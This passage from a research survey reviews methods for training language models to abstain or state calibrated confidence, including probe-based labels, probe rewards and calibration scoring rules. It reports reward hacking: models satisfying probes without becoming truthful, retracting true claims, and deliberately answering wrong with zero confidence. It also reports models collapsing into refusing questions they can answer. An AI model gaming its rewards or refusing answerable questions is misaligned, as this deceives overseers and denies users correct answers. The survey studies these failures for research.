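A probe that works on trivia may fail on other tasks. The Llama 3.3 70B probe that scored 0.83 on trivia scored 0.50 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which is no better than guessing. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with probes that predict whether a finished answer is correct. They trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred well among three sets of general factual questions but poorly to or from biology and mathematics.

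More varied training data didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained only on that one. A probe trained on all seven did almost as well as the specialized probes, so a shared probe needed examples from each domain.

Azizian and colleagues attribute this to differences between the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular (orthogonal), and the researchers call them near-orthogonal. That term is loose, because two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space used here would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Two directions with a similarity of 0.4 would share a good deal, even if not enough for one probe to replace the other.

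Researchers disagree about how far a probe can transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that none of the tested detectors beat chance on unfamiliar data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when a model was lying to please the user or had been told to play a dishonest person. Training a probe on all the domains together fixed this.

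These results all support labeling some examples from every domain where a probe will be used. Someone training a model to abstain can do this for the training questions, but not for every subject users will later ask about.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but that information may not affect whether the model answers, and it may not be about the model's knowledge. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict Llama 3.1 8B's success from the question's text alone, using embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. It scored 0.85 on new trivia questions, while the probe scored 0.80. The question's subject and wording were therefore enough to predict most of what the probe could predict. On questions about birth years, which neither was trained on, the probe scored 0.72 and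 the text classifier 0.63, so the activations did contain some information more specific to the model.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behavior changes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Javier Ferrando and colleagues that found directions that affect whether a model declines to answer. The low probe scores for "I don't know" responses fit that result but don't establish it, since an obscure question could cause both the low score and the response.

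A probe that ranks candidate answers, like the one in *Inside-Out*, would mark too many questions as known if it were used to supply ignorance labels. Training the probe to predict the model's own success would avoid this mistake, because the labels would then describe what the model does.

### Using a probe to clean the labels

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used a probe to decide which ignorance labels to trust. Their method, GeoDe, prepares data for supervised fine-tuning. First, a model answers 10,000 trivia questions once each. Questions it gets right count as known and the rest as unknown, and the researchers train a logistic regression probe on these labels. For each of the remaining questions, about 77,600, they compute the distance from the probe's boundary between known and unknown:

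d = |w · x + b| / |w|

Here x is the question's activations, and w and b are the probe's learned parameters. The model trains only on the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary. It learns to give the reference answer to those on the known side and "I don't know" to those on the unknown side.

An and colleagues argue that questions near the boundary, which they call the "gray zone", have unreliable labels because of lucky guesses and formatting errors. The table shows Qwen3-8B's reliability after training on different selections, using the same score out of 100 as the FiSCoRe experiments.

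| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from one answer, no filter (*R-Tuning*) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Labels from the probe, no filter | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Labels from the probe, nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Labels from the probe, middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Labels from the probe, farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong samples | 76.2 | 60.0 |

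Selecting the farthest questions helped, but using the probe's labels without a filter brought no consistent gain. GeoDe helped Llama-3-8B more, beating *R-Tuning* by 2.7 points on TriviaQA and 5.3 on Natural Questions. But the method in the last row of the table comes close to GeoDe without using activations. With activations from the end of the answer instead of the question, GeoDe scored 75.6 on TriviaQA, slightly below the filter based on ten samples. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out uncertain questions, however the designer identifies them.

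These results don't show that the remaining labels are truer. Among the questions nearest the boundary, the probe scored below 0.6, close to guessing. An and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels, but the probe may be unable to read these cases. Some of the questions could also be ones the model gets right about half the time. If so, a label based on one answer is random, and neither "known" nor "unknown" is really correct. An and colleagues did not resample the discarded questions to check. Their test also counts a question as known if the original model answered it correctly once, so it has the same weakness as the labels. Drawing 100 new answers to some questions near the boundary and some far from it would show which labels were wrong and which questions were between known and unknown.

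Easily separated questions may also be the least informative. Among correct answers about birth years, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the highest scores for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A model doesn't need much training to answer those. Filtering removes the questions near the threshold, where the choice between answering and abstaining is hardest. A question with a success rate of 0.5, for example, would pass the ten-sample filter only 0.2% of the time. The model must then learn where to stop answering without those questions.

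In one of An and colleagues' examples, the probe disagrees with the reference answer. The question is where the Latin language originated, and the reference answer is "Italic languages". After the model was given two passages, the probe estimated a 0.72 chance that the model knew the answer. The model answered "River Tiber", which the researchers present as a hallucination caused by irrelevant text. But the first passage traces Latin to the region around the River Tiber, which is a better answer to a "where" question. The probe may therefore have been right to contradict the label.

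### Rewarding a model with probe scores

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to supply the reward itself. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to correct or withdraw false claims in long factual responses. Withdrawing a claim is a form of abstention that leaves the rest of the response in place. In one example, the model named the parents of the YouTuber PewDiePie, then added that it didn't know anything about their names.

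The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. Gemma wrote four responses to each of about 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 validation prompts. Gemini extracted about five million claims from them and checked each claim twice with web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and the rest had too little information to judge or got conflicting verdicts. Gemma then chose whether to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim. Gemini judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

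Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels. Two form a monitor, in which one probe finds the claims in a text and the other estimates whether each claim is false. The remaining two grade the response to a flagged claim, one for retractions and one for corrections. These probes are larger than the single direction described earlier but small compared with Gemma.

During reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged claims it rated at least 70% likely to be false. The model in training wrote 32 possible interventions for each flagged claim, and the retraction or correction probe scored them. Interventions that the original Gemma rated unreadable or vague received no reward or a small penalty. Because retractions are easier than corrections, the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adjusted it to keep about six corrections for every four retractions.

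The headline result, a 58% fall in hallucination, is for the trained model together with the monitor. When the monitor flagged a claim, the model drafted 32 interventions, took the most common action among them, and used the draft the probe scored highest. The program then inserted that draft into the response, and the model continued from there. The next table shows the average number of false claims per response over three training runs.

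| Stage | False claims per response | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with interventions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after allowing for the claims that the interventions resolved or damaged | 7.4 | 58% |

Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from the effect of the inserted interventions on later text, since responses tended to be more careful after a correction. The last 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. Using 32 drafts instead of one made little difference, as the paper's detailed results work out to a reduction of about 57% with a single draft.

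By the same calculation, the monitor and inserted interventions reduced hallucinations by 31% in the original Gemma, without any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning Gemma on the graded interventions raised the reduction to 39%, though in a single run. Reinforcement learning therefore added a good deal, but the monitor and inserted interventions alone achieved more than half of the headline reduction.

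### What the probes save

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the grader for the first 300 updates would have cost $344,064. The probes cost $3,818, about 90 times less. The estimate for Gemini covers only searches, at $35 per thousand, so it may be too low.

The factor of 90 leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data. At the same price per search, checking five million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 interventions would cost roughly $58,000. Including that cost would reduce the saving for a single training run to between five- and sixfold. The saving would grow if developers reused the probes in later runs.

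The probes were also better than Gemma's written ratings at selecting interventions. Using the probes to choose the best of 256 interventions by the untrained model resolved 34% of the false claims that the monitor had caught, compared with 22% using Gemma's written ratings of its own interventions. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written ratings made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's activations therefore contained useful information that was missing from its written ratings. The comparison favors the probes, however, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, while the written ratings relied on a prompt.

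### Checks for gaming

A model trained against a probe can come to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful. Prasad and colleagues looked for several signs of this. Without inserted interventions, the trained model made 63.4 claims per response, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. In a blind comparison of about 1,000 pairs of responses, Gemini preferred the trained model's response 50.9% of the time, so general quality hadn't fallen. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-percentage-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

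The most direct evidence comes from Gemini's grades on new responses. With one attempt per claim, the share of caught false claims that the model corrected rose from 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13% to 36%. If the model had learned only to raise its probe scores, these figures should not have risen. But Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels, using the same instructions and tools. The probes, and then the model, could learn an error that Gemini makes consistently, and Gemini would still grade the result as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often Gemini was wrong.

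After training, Gemma almost never stood by a true claim that the monitor had flagged, which looks less like honesty than the other changes in the detailed results. The monitor flagged about one true claim per response, and before training Gemma stood by 37% of them. Gemma had learned to back down whenever the monitor flagged a claim, true or false, because standing by a claim received no reward, while any clear and specific correction received at least 0.1, even if the probe gave it a very low score. The 58% figure accounts for this damage, about three true claims challenged for every ten false ones resolved.

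The model sometimes also retracted too much. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, it corrected one false detail and later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept withdrawing whatever it said about the case. The researchers saw this kind of breakdown in about 3% of responses.

### Reading a frozen copy of the model

To make gaming harder, Prasad and colleagues fed the student's text into a frozen copy of the original Gemma and ran the probes on that copy instead of on the student. Training changes the student but not the frozen copy, so the student can change its reward only through the words it writes. The checks for readable and specific text limit those words, as does a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

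After training, the researchers used the correction and retraction probes to choose among 32 interventions, once with the student's activations and once with the frozen copy's. The chosen interventions resolved about 55% of the caught false claims in both cases. The probes therefore still worked on the student, which suggests that training had not disturbed the information the probes rely on. However, all the reported training runs with probe rewards used the frozen copy, so the results don't show how much worse training on the student's own activations would have been.

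Freezing the copy doesn't correct the probe's mistakes. Suppose the probe mistakes one bad correction in 100 for a good one. Among 32 bad corrections, there is a 28% chance of at least one such mistake, and the intervention that benefits from it gets the highest reward in its group. Training then makes similar text more likely. The probe's error rate on the student's writing can therefore rise well above the 1% researchers measured beforehand, even though the probe hasn't changed. The frozen model that scored self-certainty failed in this way.

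Prasad and colleagues trained for only 360 updates and acknowledge that further training might make evading the probe easier than learning to be accurate. They also propose sending cases to a more expensive grader when the probe's confidence is low. This would miss the probe's high-confidence errors, which give the student the most reward. To find those, the grader would also have to check a random sample of the interventions that the probe scored highly.

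## Rewards that need no label of ignorance

Failed samples, semantic entropy and probes all give uncertain labels, and training can amplify their errors. A designer can also avoid labeling which questions the model doesn't know. The argument for this is that users need to know how likely an answer is to be right, whatever the reason. If a grader checks answers against a reference, and training rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, the model should learn to abstain when its chance of being right falls below Chow's threshold.

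The claim about users mostly holds, but the claim about grading holds only where someone has a reference answer, a test or a proof checker, and most questions users ask have none of these. The most disputed claim is that graded outcomes are enough to teach the threshold.

### The chance that this answer is right

Two attempts at the same question can have different chances of success, because one may contain an early mistake. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use this difference to stop a model partway through a solution. They trained a small probe on graded solutions to estimate, at every token, the chance that the final answer would be right. The method stops the model when the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining, which the designer sets. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When the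 method withheld 90% of the answers, 64% of the remaining ones were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. An ignorance label applies to the question, so it would be the same for every attempt and could not have distinguished between them.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model has written an answer, the answer is already right or wrong, so the "chance" that it is right reflects the predictor's uncertainty. Suppose a model answers ten questions about first gigs, naming the same band each time a question is repeated, and six of the ten answers are right. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the six from the four, the best confidence it can give is 0.6 for all ten, including "The Stone Roses" for the Boardwalk. Semantic entropy would be zero on all ten questions. A model trained on grades can therefore learn how often its consistent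 answers are wrong, even when it can't tell which ones are.

### Two comparisons that seem to clash

Wei and colleagues compared rewards with and without their ignorance label, which marked a question as unknown after 256 failures. The table shows averages over four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents. Truthfulness is again the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

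| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 4.5 |
| Binary with label | 50.0% | 38.3% | 11.7 |
| Ternary | 44.4% | 18.8% | 25.6 |
| Ternary with label | 42.1% | 18.9% | 23.2 |

Adding the label improved results under the binary reward and slightly worsened them under the ternary one. Under a binary reward, an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer, so the label provides the only incentive to abstain. A ternary reward already provides one, so the label is less useful. The 2.4-point drop under the ternary reward could be variation between training runs. Truthfulness fell on all four benchmarks, but the same trained model produced all four results, so they are not independent.

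Gao and colleagues found the opposite with KARL, which labels a question as unknown when all eight samples in a group fail. They rank methods by a reliability score:

Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T

where T, U and F are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The next table gives their results on Natural Questions, with truthfulness worked out from the same figures.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Rely | Truthfulness |
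|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 59.8 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 66.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL without its first stage | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 26.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 51.3 | 2.1 |

KARL's Llama model gave more correct answers than the ternary model, but also more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, KARL scores higher only when λ is below 1.5. For Qwen, the ranking depends on the metric, because KARL nearly doubles the Rely score but has lower truthfulness.

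In the run without the first stage, KARL's labeling rule applied throughout training, and the results were close to those of the plain ternary reward. Most of KARL's lead therefore comes from its first stage, in which half the questions use a binary reward. A fairer test of the label would follow the same first stage with a ternary reward, but the paper's ablations don't include one.

The setups also differed. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG with retrieved documents and let the model reason before answering, while Gao and colleagues used no documents and limited answers to 64 tokens. Together, the two studies show that a label can replace a missing penalty for wrong answers, but they give little reason to think a label helps once that penalty is in place.

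Wei and colleagues also provide direct evidence that a model can learn from grades alone when to abstain. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, their model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5%. The model trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

### How a penalty can silence a model

In Gao and colleagues' ternary runs, accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes. With the smallest, 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. This is the "abstention trap" that KARL's first stage is designed to avoid. Gao and colleagues also sampled eight responses per question from two untrained models on two datasets. Among the groups of eight that could influence abstention, the most common type contained only wrong answers and abstentions, a mix that always favors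 abstaining.

A label doesn't remove this pressure, since KARL's rule also rewards abstention in those groups. *UCPO*, another training method, instead normalizes rewards for definite answers separately from rewards for expressions of uncertainty, so that neither kind affects the other's average.

Che and colleagues explain more generally how a ternary reward can lead to silence. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. If a is the probability that the model answers a question, the gate's setting v is the log-odds of answering, ln(a / (1 − a)). Training changes v in proportion to

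a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)]

where p is the success rate, v₀ is the gate's original setting, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The term (1 + λ)p − λ is positive above Chow's threshold and negative below it, so the reward pushes in the right direction. The term with β pulls the model back towards its original behavior.

The factor a(1 − a), where a is the fraction of the time the model answers, scales the effects of both the reward and the pull towards the original model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 at 1%, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%, so neither has much effect once the model has almost stopped answering. The penalty for complete silence is also small. For a model that initially answered 88% of the time, it is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.002 points of reward with a typical β of 0.001.

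If every question had its own gate, the model would still end up close to Chow's rule. Parameters shared between questions cause the problem. Suppose the model answers 90% of half the questions correctly and 20% of the rest, with λ = 4.5. Answering gains an average of 0.45 on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. Before the model has learned to separate the two kinds, closing the gate on all questions improves the average reward. By the time it can learn to reopen the gate for the easy ones, the factor a(1 − a) has made learning very slow.

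In Che and colleagues' simulation of this case, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions, but the trained policy answered none. With λ = 1, answering every question earns a positive reward on average, and the trained policy did not collapse in this way. A developer could easily miss the collapse, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering.

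GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a separate distortion. When a group contains only one answer, the division moves the threshold to 0.5, so training encourages answering on questions with success rates between 0.5 and Chow's threshold. When more of the samples are answers, the penalty takes effect again and training discourages answering. According to Che and colleagues' analysis, the model settles at roughly one answer per group on these questions, so the group size determines how often it abstains. Some training programs discard groups in which every sample has the same reward and draw new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average push per sample unchanged.

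### Silent on questions it could solve

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of trivia questions for which answering everything would lose reward. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion from that division could not cause a collapse. The model's first token had to either signal an answer or refuse, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering.

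The researchers then tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer well. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the ability to answer. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The penalty on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones. By the end, the measured effects of both the reward and the pull towards the original model were essentially zero.

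A single run with a 7B model collapsed just as quickly, gave almost no answers for about 6,000 updates, and then recovered on most of the questions. The collapse isn't always permanent, but many training runs would end before such a recovery.

These experiments don't contradict Wei and colleagues' success. With λ = 1, GRPO's distortion leaves the threshold at 0.5. When given documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model started with slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, so answering everything didn't lose reward. Gao and colleagues' Llama model started with 38.7% correct and 55.3% wrong, which meets the theory's condition for collapse. That condition is necessary but not sufficient. Wei and colleagues' runs without documents started with more wrong answers than right ones and didn't collapse. Che and colleagues haven't tested refusals that a model can word freely, without a fixed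 first token.

### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to give a confidence with every answer, and to leave abstention until people use the model. Damani and colleagues had already trained models to state their confidence. For an answer with stated confidence c, their reward is

R = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability.

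Suppose the model answers "Oasis" and has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Honesty pays best, and this is true for any chance p, because the average reward simplifies to

p² − (c − p)².

The second term is smallest when c = p, which leaves p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with confidence 0.3, would earn 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with confidence 0 would earn nothing.

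The program then applies Chow's rule only when someone uses the model. If the confidence in "Oasis" is 0.6, the program shows that answer when the penalty λ is 1 and withholds it when λ is 4.5. The developer can change λ without retraining the model.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

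| Training | HotpotQA correct | HotpotQA calibration error | Six other tests correct | Six other tests calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, since asking the model trained on the binary reward to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

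Good calibration is not enough for abstention, however. A model that stated a confidence of 0.62 for every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score would be about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model (lower is better). The trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On mathematics, the figure was 67% for the trained model and 78% for the second model. The stated confidence is therefore accurate on average but only moderately useful for deciding which answers to withhold. On unfamiliar tests, a calibration error of 0.21 would also put many answers on the wrong side of the threshold.

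Che and colleagues trained on a similar reward that gave correctness twice the weight, and read the confidence from a small component attached to the model's activations. In the 1.5B model, the share of well-known questions whose answers the program would show rose from 47% to about 80%, whereas the ternary reward had led the model not to answer. They haven't tested confidence that the model states in words.

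It can be difficult to train a model to change the confidence it states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt to train Qwen3-14B on trivia with a reward like Damani and colleagues'. After 437 updates, the average stated confidence was still about 0.92, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced the calibration error to 0.031. The researchers had done little tuning of the reinforcement learning runs. One possible cause is that nearly every sample stated the same confidence, so training had no better alternative to reinforce. Granite had this exploration problem with "I don't know".

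### When a wrong answer pays

A reward for confidence creates a new way to game training. A model can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is surely wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Whether this pays depends on how much weight correctness has. If the Brier score counts double, the average reward for an honest answer becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success then averages −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0.

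*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models learn to do this. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
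| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy hardly changed with equal weights, but with the double weight the model lost more than half its correct answers on hard questions. By the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0, which is in effect abstention. On the harder mathematics dataset, DeepMath, the double weight reduced accuracy to almost zero, but it did not visibly lower accuracy on BigMath, where the model could solve most of the easy and medium problems. This pattern resembles the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, though neither paper tests the connection.

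Other scoring rules carry the same risk. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it has no lower limit, so the penalty for a confident mistake can far exceed the reward for a correct answer. When Tan and colleagues added it to a correctness reward of 1, a model with a success rate below about 0.65 could expect more reward from failing deliberately than from trying to succeed. In their tests, they prevented this by limiting the stated confidence to a range that excludes values near 0 and 1 and giving the logarithmic term less weight.

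Equal weights are safe in theory, but they give the model little reason to improve on hard questions. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% increases the average reward p² by only 0.0003. If correctness has twice the weight, the gain is about 0.01, which is one reason Che and colleagues recommend giving it more weight than the Brier score. Some evidence suggests this matters in practice. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* reports that accuracy under Damani and colleagues' reward peaked after about 400 updates and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving. On one dataset, a small model used only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

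### What the grade leaves out

A model's stated confidence predicts whether the grader will accept an answer, so the grader's mistakes distort it. If the grader accepts a random 60% of correct answers, a model that is always right gets the highest reward by stating 0.6. This does less damage than under a ternary reward, where a grader that rejects more than half of correct answers can make a model stop answering. Here the model keeps answering, and a developer who checks some answers by hand can discover that 0.6 should be 1.0. If the grader always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can earn the full reward by giving such answers with complete confidence. For example, "A Manchester band" would earn the full reward on the Boardwalk question if the grader counted it as correct and the model stated a confidence of 1.0.

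Even with a perfect grader, low confidence doesn't show why the model is likely to fail. A confidence of 0.1 could mean that the model never encoded the fact, that it can't recall the fact from this wording, or that the question lacks necessary information. The remedy is to search in the first case, to reason before answering in the second, and to ask the user for the missing detail in the third.

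When a modified HotpotQA question lacks the necessary paragraphs, the most useful response may be to say so. But the reference answer is unchanged, so the grader marks "not enough information" as wrong, and the reward favors a low-confidence guess. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should make such a guess or state with full confidence that information is missing. To reward the second response, a designer would need to label which questions have missing paragraphs. This label describes the question rather than the model's knowledge, and it is easy to make here because the researchers removed the paragraphs themselves.
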